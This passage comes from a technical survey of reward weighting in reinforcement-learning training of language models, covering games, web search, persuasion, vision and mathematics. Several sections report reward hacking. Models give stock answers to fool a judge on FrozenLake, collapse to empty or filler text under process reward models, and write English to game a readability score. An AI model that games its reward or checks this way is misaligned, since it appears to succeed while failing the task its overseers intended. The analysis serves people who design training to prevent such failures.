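| 3D navigation | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Robot arm | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.82 |

More than half of the overall gain comes from Sokoban. Image reconstruction had no reasoning reward, so its gain of 0.01 comes from the credit assignment alone. For the other tasks, the table shows only the combined effect of the two changes. Training curves suggest that the reasoning reward helps consistently on its own, while the new credit assignment gives larger but less reliable gains. The benefit also varied between models. On Sokoban, the two changes together raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.63 to 0.92, but a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model only from 0.36 to 0.39.

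Requiring the descriptions without rewarding their accuracy raised the overall score from 0.67 with free-form reasoning to 0.76. Rewarding accuracy added less, raising the score from 0.76 to 0.82, so comparing a rewarded model with one that reasons freely would have overstated the effect of the reward.

Models could also exploit the judge. Late in training on FrozenLake, they gave stock answers such as "The player will be at the position of the gift" in very different positions. The gift marks the goal, and the judge's instructions count any prediction as correct once the player is there. Wang and colleagues found this behaviour more often with the two-level credit assignment, which made training more effective at increasing whatever the judge rewarded.

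To address this, they had a language model turn each description into a list of objects and positions, which a program could compare with the true state. In Sokoban, they also subtracted 0.1 when a sentence was among the model's most frequent ones and its accuracy score was below 0.7, so the model could repeat a correct sentence without a penalty.

### Removing one reward at a time

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a model to consult a poker solver during its reasoning. The reward had three parts. The answer reward was 1 if the model's move matched the solver's and −1 if it didn't. The other two parts rewarded correct formatting and successful calls to the solver. The researchers then removed each part in turn and measured the chips the model won or lost over 100 games of Leduc poker against NFSP and DMC, which learned through self-play, and CFR+, an algorithm that approaches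 an equilibrium strategy.

| Reward in training | Against NFSP | Against DMC | Against CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | +11.5 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Without the format reward | +11.5 | +1.0 | −4.0 |
| Without the tool reward | +9.0 | +0.5 | −5.5 |
| Without the answer reward | −58.5 | −72.0 | −54.5 |
| Untrained model | −57.5 | −73.0 | −68.5 |

The format and tool rewards made little measurable difference. A single hand can move up to 14 chips, so gaps of one to three chips over 100 games could easily be due to chance. Without the answer reward, the model played about as badly as the untrained model, even though it had learned from expert examples how to call the solver.

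The experiment shows how training goes when only the secondary rewards remain, which is the limit of giving them a very large weight. It does not compare rewarding results with rewarding reasoning, because the answer reward is itself dense. That reward grades every move against the solver, regardless of who wins the hand.

Dai and colleagues also had a language model grade the reasoning on three scales from 0 to 2. Without the answer reward, the grade for using game-theoretic principles instead of rough intuition fell only slightly, from 1.96 to 1.89. The grade for factual accuracy fell from 1.95 to 1.08, and the grade for consistency between reasoning and move from 1.91 to 1.45. A dense reward based on the first grade alone would have given the failed model almost the same score as the successful one.

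The earlier Leduc experiment had a similar mismatch between reasoning grades and returns. The model's average reasoning grade rose from 1.16 before training to 1.47 after imitation and training with the sparse reward, but it also lost more chips.

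## Weight experiments in web search and persuasion

The sweep by He and colleagues covered three weights in one card game. In most similar sweeps for web search, persuasion and visual reasoning, a middle value also works best. But few include repeat runs with different random seeds, and in one the weight hardly affects the results.

### Rewarding searches that make the answer likelier

TRACE, the search method of Tao and colleagues, rewards each tool call (a search, an opened page or a text lookup) for closing the gap between a frozen model's prediction and the known answer. The gap after k calls is

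d_k = 0.1 − (average log-probability per token of the answer)

A log-probability is never above 0, so the gap never falls below 0.1. The next call earns the log-ratio of the gap before it to the gap after it:

δ_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

Halving the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose the gap starts at 4 and four calls take it to 4, 2, 2 and 0.5. The calls earn 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.39, which sum to log(4/0.5), or 2.08. This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so adding useless calls can't raise it.

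In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the model has to find the earlier name of a database company. Its seven tool calls and final answer earned 1.18, −0.12, −0.19, −0.14, 0.43, 5.44, 0.02 and 0.00. The sixth call, a reworded search, found a page that gave the old name. In another example, a text lookup on an incomplete page found no match, and the model wrongly took this as evidence against the right answer. The lookup earned −4.05.

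In training, Tao and colleagues reward each call with a weighted average of its own δ and the next two, because a search often only lists a link, and the gap closes when the model opens the page on the next turn. The weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, each divided by their sum, 2.44. In the middle of a long search, opening a page with a δ of 3 therefore adds 0.98 to the reward of the call before it. That is fair if the earlier call found the page, but a wasted call in the same position gets the same credit. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged reward no longer depends only on the two endpoints.

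### A sweep with an unclear scale

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions over a fixed set of documents, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2%. Outcome-only GRPO raised this to 30.0%, and TRACE raised it to 35.6%. TRACE also beat outcome-only GRPO on three open-web benchmarks. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it did better on all four benchmarks, so the advantage appeared in more than one pair of training runs.

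The weight sweep is weaker evidence because its coefficients are reported inconsistently. As the weight on the turn reward increased, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.6%, 35.6%, 34.5% and 31.1%. Tao and colleagues say the first two scores used coefficients of 1 and 3, and the later scores used larger values. But their stated default is 0.2, and the appendix also lists 0.2 for the larger model without explaining the difference. The 35.6% score is also the main result, which should have used the default.

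The sweep may use different units, or its labels may belong to another ablation. The averaging window defaults to 3 turns, and the sweep over its length also peaks at 35.6%. Whatever the explanation, performance seems to rise and then fall, but a designer can't determine from these scores which weight to use.

The sweep also varies the strength of the outcome signal, because the turn reward for the last three tool calls includes a share of the outcome advantage. With the settings of the main experiments, the last call's turn reward includes 1.6 times the outcome advantage before the turn weight is applied. In total, that call receives 1.32 times the outcome advantage at a turn weight of 0.2 and 5.8 times at a turn weight of 3.

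Tao and colleagues note that they ran each ablation only once and that small differences are only indicative. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to about 2.3 points. The three highest scores in the sweep differ by about that much or less, while the score of 31.1% is about two standard errors below the peak.

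Different training seeds add further variation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained with the same exact-match reward on three seeds and got scores of 0.301, 0.264 and 0.249. That 5.2-point range is wider than the range of scores in TRACE's weight sweep, although the models and tests differ. The exact-match reward came last on all three seeds, behind two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words. But the order of those two changed with the seed, so either could have come first in a single run.

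### A second search sweep

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, varied the weight on a different dense reward for search. Their training questions each combine several facts about unnamed people, places or things. A language model splits the question into those facts, and a judge checks how many of them the final response establishes. A fact counts only if the response names everything it involves, cites pages that support it and connects it to the answer through other supported facts. The reward for a response is

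(1 − α) × outcome + α × outcome × evidence score

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and the evidence score is relative to the best in the group. Only right answers can earn the evidence reward. In terms of the dense weight used so far, ω is α/(1 − α), so α = 0.3 corresponds to about 0.43 and α = 0.5 to 1.

The scores below are percentages for a 4-billion-parameter model on four search benchmarks, with a simple average added.

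| α | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
| 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 | 32.4 |

Scores on all four benchmarks peak at α = 0.3, but each row tests a single trained model, so one lucky run at 0.3 would raise all four scores. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They attribute the decline at 0.5 to the model being distracted from finding the right answer, though even at 0.5 it scored higher on every benchmark than with the outcome reward alone.

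The best weight also depends on which drawbacks the designer considers. In *Search-G1* (2026), raising one of the reward coefficients to 0.8 improved exact-match accuracy but made the model search more.

### Measuring a simulated listener's beliefs

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, measure the listener because persuasion has no known answer whose probability a frozen model could track. Their method, PROBE-RPO, trains a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade a frozen 14-billion-parameter model that plays a person with a hidden reason for resisting. The listener may accept, accept on one condition, reject the proposal or end the conversation undecided.

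After each reply, the software copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The software then discards the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation. The score for each question is the listener's probability of answering "yes" minus its probability of answering "no", which ranges from −1 to 1. The belief score B is the average of the three scores, and the reward for a turn is half the change in B.

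In one test conversation, a lab manager asks a senior scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. On the third turn, the manager proposes a 30-day procedure with no forms or committees. The three scores go from −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96 to 0.99, −0.64 and 1.00, so B rises from −0.98 to 0.45 and the turn earns about 0.72. The scientist now feels understood and more open, but still doesn't find the manager persuasive. The persuasiveness score turns positive on the next turn, when the manager lets the scientist set the terms.

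Training credits each turn with the belief rewards from that turn to the end of the conversation. Because the final belief isn't fixed, these rewards act as a bonus for ending with a high belief, so the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply.

The outcome reward is 3 for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A separate judge adds between −2 and 2 for the persuader's strategy over the whole conversation. The weight λ multiplies the belief reward, so it corresponds to ω.

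### Persuasion results at three weights

Liu and colleagues trained one model at each of three weights and tested seven saved versions on 120 new scenarios. The last column gives the share of full acceptances by the listener among conversations that ended with a belief above 0.5.

| λ | Training step | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Mean final belief | Full acceptance when belief is above 0.5 |
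|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 21.7% | 23.3% | 0.46 | 31.7% |
| 0 | 80 | 35.8% | 20.8% | 0.56 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 52.5% | 20.8% | 0.67 | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50.8% | 14.2% | 0.56 | 70.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 0.67 | 38.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 25.0% | 30.0% | 0.58 | 35.3% |
| 1 | 80 | 17.5% | 43.3% | 0.58 | 22.4% |

At step 60, the only step tested for all three weights, full acceptance was 21.7% for λ = 0, 52.5% for λ = 0.5 and 25.0% for λ = 1. The best checkpoint for each weight reached 35.8%, 52.5% and 30.0%, respectively.

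The comparison at step 60 puts λ = 0 at a disadvantage because that run was still improving. Its acceptance rate rose by 14 points over the next 20 steps, and a later version might have done even better. λ = 0.5 still leads the step-80 version of λ = 0 by 16.7 points, about 2.6 standard errors for 120 scenarios, so the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain the gap. The training seed could explain it, since each weight was run only once. Picking the best versions on the test scenarios also slightly inflates their scores.

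Part of the gain at λ = 0.5 probably comes from groups in which all four conversations got the same outcome reward, which alone gives no training signal. These made up 21.0% of groups at λ = 0, rising to about 35% late in training. At λ = 0.5, they made up 10.3% of groups, and the belief reward supplied a signal in 83% of them, leaving under 2% of all groups without one. When the belief reward is the only signal, training favours whichever conversation left the listener most receptive, even if all four failed.

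### Convinced listeners who do not commit

With λ = 1, the version from step 50 left listeners with the same mean belief as the best version at λ = 0.5 (0.67), but got full acceptance in 30.0% of conversations instead of 52.5%, so the problem was not a failure to convince listeners. Across the seven versions, final belief did not predict acceptance (rank correlation 0.18, p = 0.70). Seven points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these two versions show that acceptance can differ by 22.5 percentage points at the same mean belief.

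Belief reward tracks outcomes much better at the level of individual conversations. Over 720 test conversations with six different persuaders, the total belief reward had a rank correlation of 0.735 with the outcome. It separates success from failure well, but hardly separates full from conditional acceptance. In training at λ = 0.5, the average total was 0.479 for full acceptance, 0.461 for conditional acceptance, 0.173 for no decision and 0.150 for rejection. A listener who accepts conditionally has already made nearly the whole change in belief, so getting a full commitment earns almost no additional belief reward.

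Liu and colleagues also labelled the persuader's moves in 5,108 messages and compared each kind of move with the belief reward and with acceptance. Explaining who would do what, and when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of acceptance, the largest increase of any move, but also with the lowest belief reward. Asking about the listener's concerns was associated with the highest belief reward but had no significant link with acceptance. Across all thirteen kinds of move, belief reward and acceptance were uncorrelated. These are associations rather than experimental results, but they give a plausible reason why putting more weight on belief would produce a persuader that listens well but doesn't secure acceptance.

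A model trained on the belief reward alone got conditional acceptance in 37.5% of conversations and full acceptance in only 19.2%.

### Why training results would have picked the wrong weight

The combined training reward is unsuitable for choosing the weight λ because λ is part of the reward. If the belief changes in a conversation add up to 0.9, they contribute 0.45 to the reward at λ = 0.5 and 0.9 for the same conversation at λ = 1.

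Choosing the weight by the acceptance rate in training avoids that problem, but it would also have led a designer to the wrong weight here. The rate peaked at 58.3% for λ = 1 and 52.1% for λ = 0.5, which favors λ = 1. On the test scenarios, however, the best version trained with λ = 1 did worse than the best versions trained with the other two weights. Between steps 60 and 80, the acceptance rate for λ = 1 rose in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on the test scenarios.

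Test conversations could last ten turns instead of six, and 95% of the test scenarios had high stakes, compared with about 48% in training. A different language model had helped to write the training scenarios, from different starting material. The model at λ = 1 scored lower in the test than in training, even though the extra turns should have made acceptance easier and the models at the other two weights scored higher. It may have learned habits that worked only under the training conditions. Testing on held-out scenarios would have revealed the drop, as long as they were separate from the ones used to report the final result.

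### A sweep in which the weight barely mattered

In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on spatial questions, such as which side of an observer an object is on. Their dense terms penalize two signs of poor reasoning. Both penalties use the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely.

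For the first penalty, the model also answers the question with a blank image in place of the picture. If it gives the same answer and its uncertainty rises and falls in nearly the same pattern, it probably ignored the picture, so the penalty applies. The second penalty applies when uncertainty rises again near the end of the reasoning. Each penalty lies between 0 and 1 before weighting, and a correct answer earns 1.

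Li and colleagues varied one weight at a time and kept the other at 0.1. The first column of scores below comes from their ablations, which each removed one penalty. The scores are average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Penalty | Weight 0 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reasoning with a blank image | 66.4 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| Late rise in uncertainty | 67.1 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |

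Plain GRPO, with neither penalty, scored 64.0. Including the penalties made a clear difference, but changing either weight by a factor of four moved the score by less than a point. The study used a single base model and doesn't report the variation between seeds, so it doesn't show that 0.1 is better than 0.2. This matters less than in the other sweeps because either value would give nearly the same score.

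### What separates flat curves from sharp ones

One difference is the range of weights. With weights of 0.2 and 0.1, Li and colleagues' penalties can lower a response's reward by at most 0.3, so a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Liu and colleagues tested only weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. *ProSR* might also have shown a sharp decline if its weights had gone up to 1 or 2.

The best evidence on the range of weights comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 32 updates. They added the reward from sampled continuations to GRPO at several weights and repeated the sweep with many seeds.

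| Dense weight | Paired seeds | Accuracy compared with outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14 | Equivalent to within 3 points |
| 5 | 8 | 12.4 points lower (95% interval 8.7 to 16.1) |

With the same reward, accuracy stays flat up to a weight of 1 and falls steeply by 5. Outcome-only training gained 5.6 points in this setting, and the fall at a weight of 5 was larger than that, so the model ended up less accurate than it was at the start. The results up to a weight of 1 are equivalent only to within 3 points, which doesn't rule out a gain of one or two. In a separate set of 43 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, no dense-reward setting beat the average gain from outcome-only training.

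The form of the reward probably matters as well. Li and colleagues' penalties have thresholds and stop once the fault is gone. Under plain GRPO, 17.9% of diagnostic responses had a clear late rise in uncertainty, compared with 0.2% after training with both penalties. By then the penalty for this fault is zero on most responses, so doubling its weight changes little. An upper limit alone isn't enough, since the belief reward in persuasion has one too. But a persuader can keep earning belief reward in conversations where it never gets a commitment, whereas a model that looks at the picture is usually doing what the question requires.

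Timing can also make a harmful weight look harmless. In the persuasion runs, λ = 1 was slightly ahead of outcome-only training at step 60 (25.0% against 21.7%) but far behind at step 80 (17.5% against 35.8%). *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that changing the reward weights affected when a secondary reward took over training, but not the final result. In its mathematical model of GRPO, the largest safe weight also differs between prompts, so a weight that suits most prompts may still be too large for some.

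## How too much weight on reasoning quality lowers final performance

Some runs with a large dense weight, such as the MiniHanabi run at ω = 0.3, did well for a while and then got worse. A decline like this has at least three possible causes. The accuracy curve looks much the same for all of them, so telling them apart requires other measurements.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
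| Flawed scorer | The scorer gives high marks to text that doesn't help the model succeed | True accuracy next to the score, and the score after rewording the same reasoning |
| Badly combined step scores | The total pays for extra steps or missing ones | The number and length of steps, and a rerun with the same scorer but a different way of combining the scores |
| Too much pressure | The policy moves too far, even though the dense signal points the right way | The direction of the dense update, the policy's entropy and its divergence from the starting model |

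### Why true performance can rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect score, or *proxy*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against each small model.

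The small model's score kept going up. The true score went up at first, reached a peak and came down. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true score closely followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is 12.2.

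Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of true score on average. The proxy overstates the gain, but pushing it higher does no harm. For the true score to fall, the errors have to follow some other pattern, such as being larger in the kind of text that training moves towards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation. Early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

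A KL penalty is the usual protection against this, but in the 2022 experiments it only made training stop earlier. At a given divergence, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work found the same curve elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data behind the proxy. If M is the number of comparisons used to train it and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the attainable gain grows roughly as

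√min(log M, K)

In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies, this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, which raises the attainable gain by only about 25%. Once the divergence K exceeds log M, increasing it further does not raise the true reward and may lower it.

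All these studies optimised the proxy alone, which corresponds to a very large ω. When the reward also includes an outcome term, a policy loses reward as it starts to fail, so performance may fall later or not at all.

### A scorer that prefers the wrong text

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on process reward models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which checks for wrong steps, and the reward was the lowest score of any step.

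With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3 to 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a scorer that checks for errors does not penalize it.

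To see what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME reworded without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 points gained in training, so 43% of the gain came from style. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content. But accuracy on the training problems stayed below 4%, so the content that earned those points was mostly wrong.

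The scorers had looked much safer before training. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, the score from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model fell by only 0.02 on average. The training run used the smaller Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a scorer can be insensitive to style in ordinary text and still respond to it in the text that training produces. Another check was also misleading. Tiwari and colleagues searched for short strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 tokens, they raised the small Skywork model's score on unseen problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The method did not work on the Qwen model, yet that was the model that failed completely in reinforcement learning.

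These runs show that a process score can rise without any gain in accuracy. They are weaker evidence of how much optimizing that score lowers accuracy, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size and no run used an outcome reward for comparison. Rewarding written reasoning heavily can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

### Step scores that pay for padding or silence

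Even a reasonable scorer can harm training if the algorithm combines its scores badly. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this sum is the main reason process reward models fail in training. Their alternative, PURE, uses the minimum score instead. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and every later step gets zero.

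One of their training examples, a problem about rotating a complex number around a point, shows the difference. The model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and six steps of solution, and got the answer wrong. The credits below leave out baselines.

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
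| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The scorer correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps, but the sum reinforces the three thinking steps and discourages all six solution steps, including the two that scored well. A model trained this way learns to think about the problem and never solve it. If the model had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54. Further thinking steps would have raised the total more, which creates the same incentive to stall as a bonus on every turn.

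With the minimum, padding a solution with extra steps can never raise the total, but leaving steps out still can. Stopping after step 3 raises the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75, because the scorer evaluates each step without the later ones as input and so doesn't penalize the missing solution. The minimum probably delays this shortcut, because training can't reinforce stopping early until the model has produced a response that does it. The sum reinforces the opening steps of ordinary wrong solutions from the start.

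Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by multiplying each score by a factor that is largest for the lowest scores, then adding up the results as usual. They tested this method on three Qwen2.5 models with about 8,000 competition problems, using a process reward model trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In the runs with both rewards, reference answers were available for only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

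| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Process reward only, minimum | Both, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

When the scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, with or without the outcome reward. By step 80, the average score had fallen to around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Because the scorer was the same in the runs being compared, the early collapse can be attributed to how the scores were combined.

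The gains from using the minimum are less certain than the collapse it avoided. The scores come from the best saved version of each run. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using both rewards gave an average score 5 points higher than using the outcome reward alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a 40-question test on which accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. The runs with process rewards also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the outcome-only run's accuracy, but that figure leaves out the compute used for scoring, which can reverse such a lead.

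Using the minimum also eventually failed when the process reward was the only reward. At step 270, the process score was still rising, but accuracy dropped sharply, and the model had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This collapse happened in every run that used only the process reward, and Tiwari and colleagues saw something similar when they used the lowest step score as the reward. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse.

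The choice of baseline can also distort the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average step score of the other responses from every step. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses each have a total score of 0.6. A response with three steps loses 0.2 three times and ends up with 0, while a response with one step keeps 0.4. The model learned to write each response as one very long step, which left the process reward model no separate steps to score.

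In another run, Cheng and colleagues kept the outcome reward and doubled the process rewards. Training went well until step 361, when long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer checker. Rewards and accuracy collapsed by step 365. Counting such responses as wrong helped little, because the model began producing kinds of repetition that the filter missed. The researchers attribute the collapse to the outcome reward wrongly crediting these responses, not to the doubled weight.

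### Too much pressure in a good direction

A large weight lowered accuracy even with the dense reward that Singh and colleagues built from sampled continuations, whose scorer had no obvious flaw. The reward's update pointed in nearly the same direction as their reference, an estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. Results were flat up to a weight of 1, and accuracy fell sharply at 5. Their sweep also covered the weights in between. The table gives the difference in accuracy from outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points, for two ways of scaling the dense credit before applying the weight.

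| Dense weight | Divided by its largest value | Divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | – |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.3 | – |
| 2 | −6.5 | – |
| 3 | −6.4 | −14.0 |
| 4 | −10.5 | – |
| 5 | – | −12.4 |

The figures for weights of 2 to 4 come from five or six seeds each, and only the 12.4-point loss in the table passed all the statistical tests. The results for weights of 4 and 5 are not directly comparable because they use different scaling. At a weight of 3, changing the scaling more than doubled the loss.

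Singh and colleagues saved the model every four updates in two pairs of runs to check whether the dense reward had started pushing it in the wrong direction. At a weight of 5, the cosine similarity between the dense update and the reference never fell below 0.969, while accuracy on a fixed set of 100 problems fell from 25% to 12% in one of the runs. Average response length stayed within 1% of that in the runs with a weight of 0.5, so neither a change in the update's direction nor padding caused the drop.

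At the high weight, the policy's entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, compared with a rise from 0.18 to 0.20 at the low weight. Its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times as large as at the low weight, so in terms of Gao and colleagues' distance d, it had moved √30, or about 5.5, times as far. The higher entropy means the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens, but the lower accuracy was not just a result of more random sampling, because the tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

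Singh and colleagues also shuffled the dense credits within each solution, which keeps their sizes but makes their direction meaningless. At a weight of 4, with the same scaling, training with the proper credits scored 7.4 points lower than training with the shuffled ones, possibly because shuffled credits partly cancel from one update to the next, while consistent credits keep moving the policy the same way.

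Accuracy kept falling, which could not happen if the reference were the exact gradient of accuracy and every update were a small step along it. In practice, the reference is estimated from sampled continuations of limited length, so it can share systematic errors with the reward it is used to check. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales the update for each parameter, so the model need not change in the measured direction. In addition, the gradient concerns sampled answers, while the tests used greedy ones. Singh and colleagues consider the results consistent with over-optimising the reward, but they leave the cause open. Over-optimisation is a plausible explanation, though an undetected error in the estimate is also possible.

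Replacing the continuations with scores from a process reward model, while keeping the outcome reward, led to losses of 0.9, 9.0 and 13.3 points at weights of 0.5, 2 and 5. This is almost the same pattern as with the continuations, so accuracy alone would not have separated the two, though each weight was tested with only three to eight seeds.

Not every bad run improved before it declined. At a weight of 5, all eight models ended less accurate than they started, and one never exceeded its starting accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the effect of the weight was erratic. Three of five runs collapsed at a weight of 5 and again at 8, with one run at each weight ending at zero accuracy, but none of the five runs collapsed at 12 or at 16. A single successful run with a large weight is therefore weak evidence that the weight is safe.

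### A healthy reward and falling accuracy

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure that the training reward did not show. The model was a search agent trained on a weighted sum of five reward terms. One measured how well the final answer matched the correct one, another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved passages, and the other three penalised too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. None scored the written reasoning, but the reward had the same structure as one with a reasoning bonus, because the model could earn the secondary terms whether or not its answer was right.

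At step 500, about 26.8% of answers on held-out questions matched the correct answer exactly. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was making about one search per question, and its measured grounding in the retrieved text was around 88%, so by those measures it appeared careful and efficient. At step 1,302, the run collapsed, with responses so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was not the underlying problem.

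Small enough weights on the secondary rewards limit how much correctness the best policy can give up, but they may be too small to teach the behaviour the rewards were added for. Verma argues that some combination of these rewards would always be available without a correct answer, but goes too far in concluding that changing the weights would only have moved the exploit somewhere else. Verma's solution was to make the secondary rewards count only to the extent that the answer was correct.

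## How normalisation changes what the weight means

Normalisation sets the relative sizes of the two terms that the dense weight ω balances, so the reasoning score's influence can change even within a single run while ω stays fixed.

### Adding first or normalising first

In the first worked example, only the first of the four answers is right, and the reasoning scores are 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. If the designer normalises each reward before adding them, training reinforces the wrong second answer once ω passes about 0.41, and favours it over the right answer above 1.63. If the designer instead adds ω times the reasoning score to the outcome reward and applies the GRPO formula to the total, the two thresholds rise to 0.83 and 3.33.

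They move because the outcome rewards have a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.433 and the reasoning scores only 0.212. Adding first keeps that difference, so the reasoning term has an effective weight of

ω × (spread of reasoning scores) / (spread of outcome rewards)

which is 0.49ω here. If the judge marked out of 10 instead of 1, the thresholds would fall to 0.083 and 0.33. With normalising first, they would stay where they were.

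*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

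The effect appeared in translation from English to Japanese, where accuracy and readability were rewarded equally but the readability scores varied more. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It eventually stopped writing Japanese and returned simple English sentences, which scored up to 0.99 for readability. With separate normalisation, the model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained with GRPO.

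Adding first has a stranger effect when every answer in a group has the same outcome. The outcome reward then drops out, leaving

A = ω(s − mean s) / (ω × spread of s) = (s − mean s) / spread of s

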